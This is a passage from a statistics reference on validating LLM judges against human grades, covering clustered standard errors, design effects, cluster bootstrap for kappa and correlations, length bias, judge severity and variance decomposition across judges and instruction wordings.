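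A better test is to compare the judge's ranking of systems with the human ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) did this for five judges and nine systems, using 4,000 head-to-head comparisons. Two judges agreed with human voters on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs of systems, another two agreed on 30, and the fifth agreed on only 21. With nine systems, the rankings alone could not show whether the disagreements were random or systematic.

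The ranking test is also easier to pass when the systems differ widely in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more varied systems can raise the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. In Landesberg and Narayan's study, the judge's raw averages ordered pairs of systems correctly 90.9% of the time, but four of the ten pairs included a deliberately bad system. Those averages were poor estimates of quality, since their 95% intervals never contained the reference value.

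Human and judge ratings can correlate weakly even after averaging over many responses. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared average ratings of 25 models by people and by a panel of three LLM judges. The correlation was 0.63 for how cautious the models were but only 0.25 for deference, which includes withholding judgement. Noise in the human ratings explains part of the low correlation for deference. Their reliability was 0.31, so even a perfect judge would be expected to reach a correlation of only about √0.31 = 0.56.

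Pooled agreement is most useful when differences between prompts are part of what a team wants to measure. A company might use a judge to find topics where its chatbot gives poor answers, or to track average quality as users' questions change from month to month. Both uses depend mainly on detecting differences between prompts, so a judge could do them well even if it could not rank responses to the same prompt.

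## Correcting the interval around the agreement figure

Pooled and within-prompt agreement both need an interval that accounts for responses sharing a prompt, and there are three main ways to compute one. Multiplying the usual variance by a design effect requires only an ICC and the cluster sizes, so it can be used to plan a study or to correct published intervals when the raw data aren't available. If the raw data are available, a cluster-robust standard error is usually better for percent agreement because it doesn't need an ICC. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts takes more computation but also works for kappa, correlations and most other statistics.

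### Multiplying by the design effect

The correction has four steps:

1. Calculate the standard error as if the N responses were independent, √(A × (1 − A) / N).
2. Estimate the ICC of the agreement indicators, or choose a plausible range.
3. Multiply the standard error by the square root of the design effect.
4. Go 1.96 corrected standard errors either side of A for a 95% interval.

In the six-prompt pilot, the judge matched the human on 16 of 24 responses, and analysis of variance gave an ICC of 0.67. The standard error is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 24) = 0.096 if the responses are treated as independent, and 0.096 × √3.0 = 0.167 after the correction. The interval widens from 48–86% to 34–99%.

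The method assumes that prompts are independent and that every pair of responses to a prompt has the same correlation. It also treats the ICC as known, which is its main weakness when there are few prompts. The pilot's ICC could be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.93, so the corrected standard error could be between 0.13 and 0.19.

When prompts have different numbers of responses, the average cluster size gives too small a design effect. A prompt with m responses has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so large clusters contribute far more pairs than small ones. If S is the sum of the squared cluster sizes, adding up the pairs gives:

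design effect = 1 + (S/N − 1) × ICC

S/N is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen response belongs to. It is never below the ordinary average cluster size, and it explains why Norwegian survey clusters averaging 19 people behaved like clusters of 44. The adjusted cluster size used to estimate the ICC is slightly below the ordinary average, so using it here would make the interval too narrow.

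The formula applies when every response has equal weight. If every prompt has equal weight instead, the variance of mean agreement is V × [ICC + (1 − ICC) × average of 1/m] / k. The table compares the two for 400 responses to 100 prompts, with 85% agreement and an ICC of 0.3.

| Responses per prompt | S/N | Design effect | Standard error, equal weight per response | Standard error, equal weight per prompt |
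|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four each | 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Two for 50 prompts, six for 50 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Two for 95 prompts, 42 for five | 23 | 7.6 | 4.9 points | 2.8 points |

In the last row, five prompts supply more than half of the responses, so the average over responses depends heavily on how well the judge handles those five. If agreement doesn't vary with the number of responses, an average that weights each prompt equally estimates the same rate and is much more precise.

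### The cluster-robust standard error

A cluster-robust standard error measures directly how much agreement varies from prompt to prompt. For a prompt with m responses and agreement rate r, m × (r − A) is the number of agreements above or below what the overall rate would predict. The standard error is:

√[k / (k − 1) × sum of (m × (r − A))²] / N

The six prompts in the pilot have surpluses of 1.33, 1.33, 1.33, 0.33, −1.67 and −2.67 agreements. Their squares sum to 15.33, so the standard error is √(1.2 × 15.33) / 24 = 0.179. Because every prompt has four responses, dividing the standard deviation of the six agreement rates by √6 gives the same result.

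The design-effect method gave 0.167 because it used A × (1 − A) = 0.222 as the variance of one indicator. With few prompts, this formula underestimates the variance on average. The variances from the pilot's analysis of variance add up to 0.254, and with that total the design-effect method also gives 0.179. With 100 prompts, the two methods hardly differ.

The cluster-robust method still assumes that prompts are independent, but it allows any pattern of correlation among responses to the same prompt, and it allows clustering to be stronger for some prompts than for others. However, it estimates the variance from only k numbers, one per prompt. If the prompts' agreement rates were normally distributed, the estimated standard error would typically be off by about a third with six prompts and by 7% with 100.

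A t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom allows for this uncertainty. The multiplier is 2.57 for six prompts, 2.26 for ten, 2.05 for 30 and 1.98 for 100, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. The multiplier should be larger when cluster sizes are very unequal, because a few large clusters then supply most of the sum.

For the pilot, the t interval is 0.667 ± 2.57 × 0.179, or 21% to 113%. An agreement rate can't exceed 100%, so the normal approximation fails here, and six prompts are too few for a useful estimate. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back keeps it between 0% and 100%, but the result, 20% to 94%, still covers most of that range.

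### Resampling whole prompts

The cluster bootstrap imitates drawing a new set of prompts. Vanbelle, in *Asymptotic variability of (multilevel) multirater kappa coefficients*, gives steps that translate to a validation set as follows:

1. Draw k prompts at random from the k in the data, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every response to each prompt drawn, and calculate the statistic.
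3. Repeat many times.

The standard deviation of the results is the bootstrap standard error. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval without assuming a symmetric distribution. If the statistic uses the prompt labels, as an ICC does, a prompt drawn twice should count as two prompts.

Resampling individual responses would ignore the clustering. Resampling prompts and then the responses within them would count the responses' chance variation twice, because the observed prompt rates already include it. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* recommends keeping clusters whole when resampling medical images, where one patient can have several lesions. It treats patients as randomly drawn, but not the lesions within each patient.

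A thousand resamples are normally enough. In *Kappa statistic for the clustered dichotomous responses from physicians and patients*, Kang, Qaqish and colleagues (2013) tried between 50 and 2,000 resamples on simulated data with 25 clusters. Simple percentile intervals changed little. For intervals corrected for bias and skewness, coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) rose until about 1,000 resamples, from 90.4% to 93.1%.

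Six prompts are also too few for the bootstrap. On average, one resample in 64 would contain only the three prompts with perfect agreement and give a rate of 100%. The bootstrap standard error is 0.163, smaller than the cluster-robust one because it lacks the factor k / (k − 1). The percentile interval is probably too narrow, although it looks more sensible than the t interval because it stays below 100%.

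| Method for the six-prompt pilot | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent responses | 0.096 | 48% to 86% |
| Design effect, normal multiplier | 0.167 | 34% to 99% |
| Cluster-robust, t multiplier | 0.179 | 21% to 113% |
| Cluster-robust on the log-odds scale, t multiplier | 0.179 before conversion | 20% to 94% |
| Cluster bootstrap, percentiles | 0.163 | 33% to 96% |

All of these methods fail if the judge matches the human on every response, because the standard error is then zero and every bootstrap resample gives 100%. A cautious team could treat each prompt as a single observation. With 30 prompts and no disagreements, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%, because at that rate 30 independent prompts would all show agreement about 5% of the time.

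### Why kappa needs its own calculation

The design effect for percent agreement can be badly wrong for kappa, because kappa also depends on chance agreement, which is estimated from the two graders' pass rates. Those pass rates vary from sample to sample and have their own clustering.

For pass-or-fail grades, a team can allow for all of this by giving each response a score:

score = [a − (1 − kappa) × ((2q − 1) × h + (2p − 1) × j)] / (1 − C)

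Here a is the agreement indicator, h is 1 if the human passes the response and 0 if the human fails it, j is the same for the judge, p and q are the human's and the judge's pass rates, and C is chance agreement. The score is a delta-method approximation of how much each kind of response raises or lowers kappa. Replacing the agreement indicators with these scores in the cluster-robust formula gives the standard error of kappa.

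In the first example in this reference, where kappa is 0.57, a response that both graders pass scores 1.51 and one that both fail scores 2.86. A disagreement scores −0.73 if the human passed the response and −0.61 if the judge did. Agreeing on a fail counts for more because fails are rarer. Clustering of fails by prompt can therefore make kappa vary from sample to sample, even if disagreements don't cluster.

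Two constructed cases show how much the design effects can differ. Each has 100 prompts, with four responses to each. In both cases, the human gives all four responses to a prompt the same grade, and the judge's errors are independent given the human grade.

| | Judge weaker on fails | Judge equally accurate on both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts the human passes | 75% | 90% |
| Judge's error rate on passes | 6.7% | 10% |
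| Judge's error rate on fails | 40% | 10% |
| Agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Design effect for agreement | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| Design effect for kappa | 1.01 | 1.96 |

In the first case, a sample with more failing prompts has lower agreement, but kappa barely changes because it happens to be near its peak. In the second, agreement is about 90% whatever the mix of prompts, but kappa drops when failing prompts are scarce because chance agreement rises. The two design effects are the same if both graders pass exactly half of the responses.

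### Kappa with few clusters

Kang and colleagues tested the cluster bootstrap for kappa with physicians as the clusters and their patients as the observations. For each appointment, the physician and the patient gave separate yes-or-no answers about what they had discussed. The table shows coverage in simulations of 25 physicians with 20 patients each, where a physician's answers about different patients had a correlation of 0.3.

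| True kappa | Coverage ignoring clustering | Coverage with the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| 0.3 | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| 0.5 | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| 0.8 | 87.7% | 94.7% |

Ignoring the clustering understated the standard error most when agreement was high, which is what teams want from a judge. At a kappa of 0.8, the ordinary formula gave an average standard error of 0.026, but the true value was 0.034.

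The bootstrap was not always better than the formula that ignores clustering. With 25 physicians, five patients each and a kappa of 0.5, its coverage was 91.8%, against 93.0% for the formula. In Kang and colleagues' real data, from 24 physicians and 157 patients, two of the three bootstrap standard errors were smaller than the ordinary ones. In their simulations of similar data, this happened in between a fifth and just over half of data sets, depending on the settings. A smaller standard error after accounting for clustering may therefore be only noise, so a team should choose its method before seeing which interval is narrower.

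Vanbelle extends the delta method to several graders. For two graders, the result reduces to an estimator that Yang and Zhou published in 2014. Vanbelle simulated 25, 50 and 100 clusters with up to ten observations each. The method worked well with 25 clusters when there were two graders, but with more graders it needed about 50 clusters and a kappa above 0.4. The number of observations per cluster had little effect on coverage. With 25 clusters and a kappa of 0.8, the percentile bootstrap did better than the delta method.

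Grades with more than two categories seem to need a similar number of clusters. Yang and Zhou (2015), in *Kappa statistic for clustered physician–patients polytomous data*, found that their estimator behaved reasonably well with 50 or more clusters and acceptably with 25. They warn that kappa itself may be biased when the correlation within clusters exceeds 0.5. Their *Weighted kappa statistic for clustered matched-pair ordinal data* (2015) covers ordered scales and assumes no particular pattern of correlation within clusters.

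Researchers with several human annotators have to choose which kappa to calculate. Vanbelle recommends Fleiss's kappa if the raters vary from item to item and Conger's if the same raters grade every item. Both average over every pair of raters. With five annotators and one judge, ten of the 15 pairs are between humans, so either kappa would mostly measure agreement among the annotators. A two-rater kappa between the judge and the aggregated human grade is closer to what a validation study needs.

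To compare judge configurations on the same responses, the team needs the standard error of the difference between their kappas. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) provides a delta method for this. The cluster bootstrap also works if the team calculates both kappas from each resample and subtracts one from the other.

### Which clusters to resample

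Ignoring clustering can make the interval for kappa too wide as well as too narrow. In *Variance estimation for the Kappa statistic in the presence of clustered data*, Ryan, Gillen and Spotnitz (2021) studied a trial in which 14 surgeons rated the severity of bleeding in 36 videos, each shown three times. In their simulations with repeated viewings, the usual formula overstated the variance of kappa by 7% to 15% when videos in the same category were equally hard to classify, and by 56% to 104% when the videos differed greatly in difficulty.

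The likely reason is that all the surgeons watched the same videos, and Ryan and colleagues wanted to generalise to new surgeons. The usual formula counts differences between videos as sampling error, but for that purpose they are a fixed feature of the test, like the hospital's 100 standard questions in the earlier example.

Ryan and colleagues therefore resampled surgeons and kept all the ratings from each one. This brought the estimated variance within 4% of the true value, with coverage of about 94%. In the trial's own data, though, the bootstrap interval for identifying bleeds eligible for treatment was wider, at 0.806 to 0.861 compared with 0.791 to 0.830.

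Using their procedure would be a mistake for most judge validations. The surgeons correspond to graders and the videos to responses, so resampling graders would show how the result might change with other annotators, but not how it might change with other prompts.

Ryan and colleagues also calculate the interval for ln((1 + kappa) / (1 − kappa)) and convert its endpoints back to kappa. Like the log-odds scale for percent agreement, this keeps the interval below 1.

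### Correlations

A simple formula applies to a correlation between judge and human scores if the true correlation is zero. When both sets of scores are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation is roughly the average of the products xy, where x is the judge's score and y is the human's.

If the judge's scores are independent of the human's, each product has variance 1. The products for two responses to the same prompt have a covariance equal to the average of x₁x₂ × y₁y₂. Independence lets this split into the average of x₁x₂, which is the ICC of the judge's grades, times the average of y₁y₂, which is the ICC of the human grades. Therefore:

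design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC of judge grades × ICC of human grades

Clustering in only one set of grades has no effect here, because the product of the ICCs is zero. This also explains why ignoring the clustering was harmless in Kang and colleagues' simulation when kappa was zero, since at that setting the physicians' answers were clustered but the patients' were not.

The scores in Landesberg's study had ICCs of about 0.65 for the judge and 0.75 for the reference. With four responses per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 2.5, so the standard error grows by a factor of about 1.6. For 400 responses, it rises from 0.050 to 0.078. A team that ignored the clustering would call a correlation of 0.12 significant because it exceeds 1.96 × 0.050 = 0.098, but it is below the corrected threshold of 0.154.

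When the true correlation is not zero, the formula can give a design effect that is too low or too high. With reversed prompts, both sets of grades have an ICC of 0, so the formula gives 1, but the correct value is 4 because the judge's errors cluster completely. With uniform prompts, it gives 2.9, but the correct value is 1. Landesberg's correlation of 0.47 is a milder case, for which the correct design effect would be about 2.3 if the scores were normally distributed.

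The formula is therefore best for testing whether there is any correlation. The cluster bootstrap is safer for an interval around a correlation clearly above zero. It also works for the within-prompt correlation, which the team should recalculate in full for each resample.

### How much wider intervals become

In the benchmarks discussed earlier, clustering by question or passage multiplied the standard error by 1.00 to 3.05. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, found similarly large effects when language models played survey respondents. A panel had up to 500 simulated people, but each was defined only by four characteristics such as age and region, with just 56 to 120 distinct combinations. Resampling combinations instead of individual respondents made the intervals 1.62 to 3.50 times as wide, with a median of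 2.27.

These ratios don't apply directly to agreement with a judge, because the outcome was how much closer a panel came to real survey results when each simulated person gave probabilities instead of choosing answers. But they show how much information is lost when repeated outputs are nearly identical. At the median ratio, a panel of 500 provides about as much information as 97 independent respondents.

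The intervals widened least for a list of life events, by a factor of 1.65 to 1.95, because simulated people with the same characteristics still gave somewhat different answers. They widened most for two British surveys, by a factor of 2.81 to 3.50. If everyone with the same characteristics answered identically and all 68 combinations were equally common, the factor would be √(500 / 68) = 2.7. Unequal cluster sizes probably account for most of the excess over 2.7.

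Clustering made much less difference in *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of factual errors in medical chatbot responses. Cecil and Freedman divided 541 responses into sections and tested how well a GPT-5 judge found the sections with errors. Against a reference that included decisions by medical experts, the judge's recall (the share of erroneous sections it found) was 71%, with an interval of 67% to 76% when they resampled whole responses. Resampling sections instead narrowed the recall intervals, but moved their limits by at most three percentage points.

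The clusters there were small, with about three relevant sections per response. For the agreement between adjudicators, Cecil and Freedman resampled sections, because they had chosen sections individually for a second adjudication. The resulting intervals do not account for any similarity between sections of the same response.

Wider intervals don't always change a conclusion. The intervals for Doudkin's 20 comparisons all excluded zero with either method because the differences were large. Wider intervals can matter more to a team that requires at least 80% agreement. In the example with 400 responses and an ICC of 0.3, the corrected lower limit of 80.2% only just meets that requirement. If half the prompts have two responses and half have six, the limit is 79.8%, and the judge no longer clearly meets the requirement.

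## Clustering by response style and by judge configuration

Clustering by prompt accounts for correlation between the grades of responses to the same prompt, but grades can also be correlated across prompts. A judge that marks down bulleted lists will misgrade lists on every topic, and a strict judge configuration will fail borderline responses on every prompt. Resampling whole prompts misses both effects because every resample has much the same mix of styles and the same configuration.

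### Style as a crossed factor

Responses to different prompts can share a length, format or responding model. If four models each answer the same 100 prompts, a response shares its prompt with three others and its model with 99, so no single grouping keeps all the related responses together.

A team could estimate an ICC for style as it does for prompts, but there are usually too few styles for a precise estimate. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three formats runs from about 0.3 to 40 times the estimate, compared with about 0.8 to 1.4 times for 100 prompts.

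Reporting agreement separately for each style is usually better. Suppose the four models in the 400-response example have agreement rates of 91%, 88%, 83% and 78%. The average is still 85%, but a company that deploys the fourth model should expect 78%. A model with style as a fixed effect, such as `agree ~ style + (1 | prompt)` in lme4, estimates the differences between only these styles. The same formula can include length as a numeric variable.

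If the team does want to generalise to new responding models as well as new prompts, it can use a two-way clustered variance. The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of observations, divided by N². Clustering by prompt counts the pairs that share a prompt, and clustering by style counts those that share a style. Pairs that share both appear twice, so one copy has to come off:

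two-way variance = variance clustered by prompt + variance clustered by style − variance clustered by prompt and style together

In the example, the three terms are 6.1, 6.1 and 3.2 squared percentage points. The third is the variance for independent responses, because each model answered each prompt only once. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 9.0, so the standard error is 3.0 points instead of 2.5. With only four models, the t multiplier is 3.18 (three degrees of freedom), and the interval extends 9.5 points either side instead of about 5.

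The formula can also give a standard error that is too small. If all four models had exactly 85% agreement, the style term would be zero and the standard error would fall to 1.7 points, below the figure for prompts alone. A cautious team would then use the larger figure. *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2019) covers data with any number of crossing groupings, so a team could in principle add a third, such as the annotator. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that clustered standard errors are unreliable in small evaluations even with one grouping, and four styles are a very small sample.

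### When humans and the judge both prefer longer answers

A preference that humans and the judge share raises their agreement, even if neither recognises quality. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested LLM judges using human votes from MT-Bench, in which annotators chose the longer of two responses about 70% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer response would match them about 70% of the time. Two graders who each independently chose the longer response with probability 0.7 would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of comparisons. Kappa would not remove the excess over 50%, because it corrects only for how often each grader picks the first or second response.

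Bellibatlu and colleagues dealt with this when they built their data set by selecting 130 comparisons so that the longer response won exactly half. A length-only rule then scored 50.8%. In their first attempt at balancing, annotators were unanimous on 16% of the comparisons in one half of the set and 54% in the other, so a judge that was good at close calls would have looked biased about length. They fixed this by matching the two halves on the pattern of votes.

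With existing data, a team can calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation between judge and human scores after removing what length predicts in each:

partial r = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

Here r is the raw correlation, a is the correlation between human scores and length, and b is the correlation between judge scores and length. If human and judge scores were related only through length, r would equal a × b and the partial correlation would be zero.

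In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) applied this to 300 responses that a small GPT-2 model wrote to 100 questions. Nine people and two small judge models scored each response from 0 to 100. The human scores correlated with response length at 0.159.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores and length | 0.091 | −0.108 |
| Judge and human scores, raw | 0.275 | 0.340 |
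| Judge and human scores, adjusted for length | 0.265 | 0.364 |

The adjustment raised Qwen's correlation because Qwen slightly favoured shorter responses while the humans slightly favoured longer ones. The rise in Qwen's correlation and the drop in Llama's are both small. Tiwari's 95% interval for the drop includes zero, and the interval for the rise runs from 0.006 to 0.051. These intervals may be too narrow, because the bootstrap resampled responses rather than questions, and each question had three responses. The responses were very short, with a median of 77 characters and a maximum of 365, so the result is weak evidence about judges that grade answers of several paragraphs.

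A partial correlation can also miss a length bias completely. In the tutorial described earlier, Kishore simulated grades in which the LLM judges rewarded length more than the human raters did. Length had a correlation of 0.56 with the LLM scores and 0.38 with the human scores, and the LLM and human scores had a correlation of 0.88 with each other. The formula gives a partial correlation of 0.87, almost the same as the raw correlation. Kishore found the bias by subtracting the human score from the LLM score and regressing the difference on length. Each standard deviation of length added 0.23 points to the difference, on a scale of 0 to 5. This test works only if the judges and the raters use the scale in the same way. If the LLM scores are simply more spread out, the difference will correlate with anything that correlates with quality, including length.

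Adjusting for length can also remove real differences in quality, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete and so better. Both the raw and adjusted correlations are therefore worth reporting.

### Agreement by responding model

A judge may also grade some model families differently from others, especially its own. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. GPT-5 judged the results on a scale of 1 to 5. Three human raters scored 54 submissions for each task to validate the judge.

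| Submissions made with | Rank correlation, judge and average human | Average judge score | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 0.179 (p = 0.37) | 3.85 | 3.52 |
| Claude models | 0.483 (p = 0.01) | 3.56 | 3.40 |

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed more closely with humans on the Claude submissions, but the evidence for that is weak. Only one of the two correlations is significant, which doesn't show that they differ significantly from each other. The reported p-values are consistent with 27 observations per family, and with samples of that size, the difference between the correlations has a p-value of about 0.2.

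The judge also scored both families higher than the humans did, by 0.33 points for GPT and 0.15 for Claude. A bias towards its own family would produce this pattern, but the difference between the two figures had a p-value of 0.07. When Morabito and colleagues added model family as a fixed effect to their main regression, the other coefficients necessarily stayed the same, to four decimal places, because every combination of the other factors had equally many GPT and Claude participants. This balance protects their main results from a constant bonus for one family, but would not if the judge were worse at telling good GPT submissions from bad ones.

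### Severity and interaction

The two rows of the table above differ in both level and correlation, which are separate problems. A judge can differ from humans in severity, meaning it is stricter or more lenient on every response. There can also be an interaction between judge and response, meaning the judge is strict on some responses and lenient on others. In this constructed example, one judge always gives a point less than the human, while the other adds a point for long responses and takes one off for short ones.

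| Response | Human | Strict judge | Judge that rewards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Short | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Long | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Short | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Long | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Short | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Exact agreement | | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation with human | | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Neither judge ever gives the same grade as the human. The strict judge's grades still correlate perfectly with the human's, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation, and adding one point to each would make them match. Adding a constant wouldn't fix the other judge's grades, even though their average equals the human's.

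The distinction is less clear for pass-or-fail grades. Suppose a human passes 75% of responses, and a stricter judge passes 65%, all of which the human also passed. The judge differs only in its threshold for passing, but the correlation is 0.79 because the stricter threshold changes some grades and leaves the rest the same, instead of shifting them all equally. A similar effect occurs at the ends of a longer scale, where grades have no room to shift further.

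Real configurations tend to differ in both ways. In *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025) used two older OpenAI models to grade 21 German medical students on their conversations with fictional patients. They ran each model at a low and a high temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, and at each temperature gave it either a plain judge instruction or one that told it to act as an expert. All eight configurations were more lenient than the two human raters, whose average grade was 3.19 out of 5.

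A higher temperature and the expert role each raised GPT-4o mini's average grade by about a quarter of a point, and together they brought it to almost 3.9. The average for the larger GPT-4o stayed between about 3.3 and 3.4 at every setting. The reliability ICC between GPT-4o and the humans was 0.41 to 0.57, similar to the 0.45 between the two humans. For GPT-4o mini it was below 0.20, even though that model's four configurations agreed well with one another, at 0.60 to 0.81. Jung and colleagues therefore warn against taking agreement among LLM judges as a sign of agreement with humans. The exact values are uncertain because the study had 21 students.

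### Splitting the variance of grades

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in grades comes from severity, interaction and other sources. Kishore's simulated data contain 120 responses, which three judge models graded five times under each of four wordings of the judge instruction. The model for each grade is:

grade = overall mean + response + instruction + judge model + their interactions + residual

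Fitting a mixed model with a random effect for each part gives the variances below.

| Part | Variance | Share | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1.089 | 67.5% | Nothing: these are the differences to be measured |
| Instruction | 0.053 | 3.3% | Exact agreement |
| Judge model | 0.077 | 4.8% | Exact agreement |
| Instruction × model | 0.009 | 0.5% | Exact agreement |
| Response × instruction | 0.052 | 3.2% | Exact agreement and correlation |
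| Response × model | 0.154 | 9.5% | Exact agreement and correlation |
| Response × instruction × model | 0.072 | 4.5% | Exact agreement and correlation |
| Differences between runs, and residual | 0.108 | 6.7% | Exact agreement and correlation |

Two coefficients summarise the table. The generalizability coefficient applies when grades are used to rank responses, so it counts only the last four parts as error: 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. The dependability coefficient applies when the level of a grade matters, as with a pass mark. It counts every part except the response as error and comes to 0.67.

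A team that only repeated one configuration would have seen a much better figure, because repeated runs keep the model and instruction the same. In the simulation, agreement between runs was 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that scored 20 responses twice without changing any score. Its reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a useless judge that repeated its scores would have had the same coefficient. The paper therefore compares three phrasings of the judge instruction. In a simulation of a judge that never varies under a fixed phrasing, this design gave an average dependability of 0.865, because it detects differences that come from phrasing.

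Response × model interactions count as error if the claim extends to other judge models, but if the same models will do all the future grading, the interactions are part of what the team is measuring. For grades averaged over four instructions and three models, Kishore's generalizability coefficient is 0.98 if the models are fixed and 0.93 if they represent other possible models.

All of Kishore's responses answer the same task, so the table has no part for prompts. In a validation set with many prompts, the response part and its interactions would each split into differences between and within prompts. A prompt × judge interaction shifts all of a judge's grades for one prompt together, so it can make the judge's disagreements with humans cluster by prompt. This interaction also helps explain why the between-configuration ICC can be lower than the within-configuration ICC.

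The method needs no human grades, which is an important limit for validation. If every judge rewards length, long responses get consistently higher grades and the response variance grows. The built-in length bias in Kishore's data contributed to a response variance of 1.089 for the LLM judges, compared with 0.871 for the human raters, and made the judges look more dependable.

### From single grades to benchmark averages

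Zhu and colleagues applied a simpler version to real grades. For each of the five models they tested on MT-Bench, they split the variance among prompts, responses to the same prompt, judges and a residual. The last two rows follow from their estimates.

| Part | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
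| Response to the same prompt | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |
| Judge's share, one grade | 22% | 18% | 21% | 29% | 26% |
| Judge's share, average over 80 prompts | 96% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Judges account for about a quarter of the variance of a single grade but nearly all the variance of a benchmark score from one randomly chosen judge, because averaging over 80 prompts divides every other part of the variance by 80 but does not reduce the part due to the judge's severity. On MindEval, the mental-health support benchmark, judges account for between 32% and 73% of the variance of even a single grade, mainly because the prompts differ so little.

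When one judge grades every model, its general severity cancels out of the comparison. But Zhu and colleagues analysed each tested model separately, so their judge variance also includes any leniency or harshness specific to that model. Their average scores suggest that on MT-Bench, roughly 60% of the judge variance is general severity and 40% depends on which model the judge is grading. The second part changes rankings. Three different models came first, depending on the judge, and Qwen came last according to the five judges together but tied for first when it was the judge.

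A judge's severity does not carry over between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* includes a separate term for this interaction between system and judge. According to the paper, only adding judges reduces it, not adding benchmark questions. Zhu and colleagues' solution, CyclicJudge, rotates five judges through the responses so that each grades the same number. In their simulated evaluations on MT-Bench, with five grades per prompt, the top model differed from the one that the five judges jointly ranked first 20% of the time, compared with 51% when one randomly chosen judge did all the grading. Because the joint ranking is the reference, rotation can't correct a bias that all five judges share. It also cancels only each judge's average offset. A judge's errors on particular prompts or responses remain in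 the residual, which is larger than the judge variance for every model in the table.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) separated some of these interactions for AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four models answered 36 prompts, and three judges classified each of the 141 usable responses as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judge instruction. An "item" here is one response with its prompt.

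| Part | Share of the variance of the average safety score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Instruction × judge | 12.4% |
| Each remaining part | under 5% |

The three parts that involve judges make up 73%. With any one judge left out, they make up between 68% and 83%. The wording of the instruction makes almost no difference on average (under 0.5%), but it affects some judges differently from others.

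These are shares of the variance of an average over 141 items. Averaging divides the item × judge variance by 141 but doesn't change the judge variance, so for a single grade the item × judge variance is about 54 times the judge variance (16.7 × 141 / 43.8). Differences in strictness between judges are therefore the main problem for the benchmark's overall score, but agreement on individual responses suffers mainly because judges disagree about which ones are unsafe. About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and the disagreement was concentrated in the rest.

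The 20.8% for items is probably too low. Messing's model has no term for the 36 prompts, so it treats four responses to one dangerous request as independent.

Collecting more data under one configuration does not reduce any of the judge parts. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena comparisons, taking the average over three judges and five wordings as the correct answer. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because they had narrowed around that one configuration's result.

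### Rewording the judge instruction

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of wording for a much larger set of judges. They gave 25 judge models 880 items from data sets with human labels. Depending on the task, the judges had to say whether a statement was true, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, or choose the better of two responses. The researchers worded the instruction for each task in five ways, for example using "accurate" in place of "factually correct".

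Each judge saw each item under two of the wordings, twice each. Some judges give different answers even to identical instructions, so the study subtracts that noise:

effect of rewording = agreement between two wordings − agreement between repeats of the same wording

For coherence, Claude Haiku gave the same rating under both wordings for 79.2% of summaries, compared with 99.8% when it received the same instruction twice. Rewording therefore lowered its consistency by 20.6 percentage points.

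The subtraction understates the influence of wording on noisy judges. If a judge answers "yes" to an item with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the expected effect is −(p − q)². The effect is −100 points for a judge that switches from always "yes" to always "no", but only −16 for one that goes from 70% "yes" to 30%. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out any judge that agreed with itself on less than 90% of a task's items, which removed 11 of 98 results.

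| Task | Items | Judges | Average effect, points | Standard error, clustered by vendor | Clearly worse than −2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
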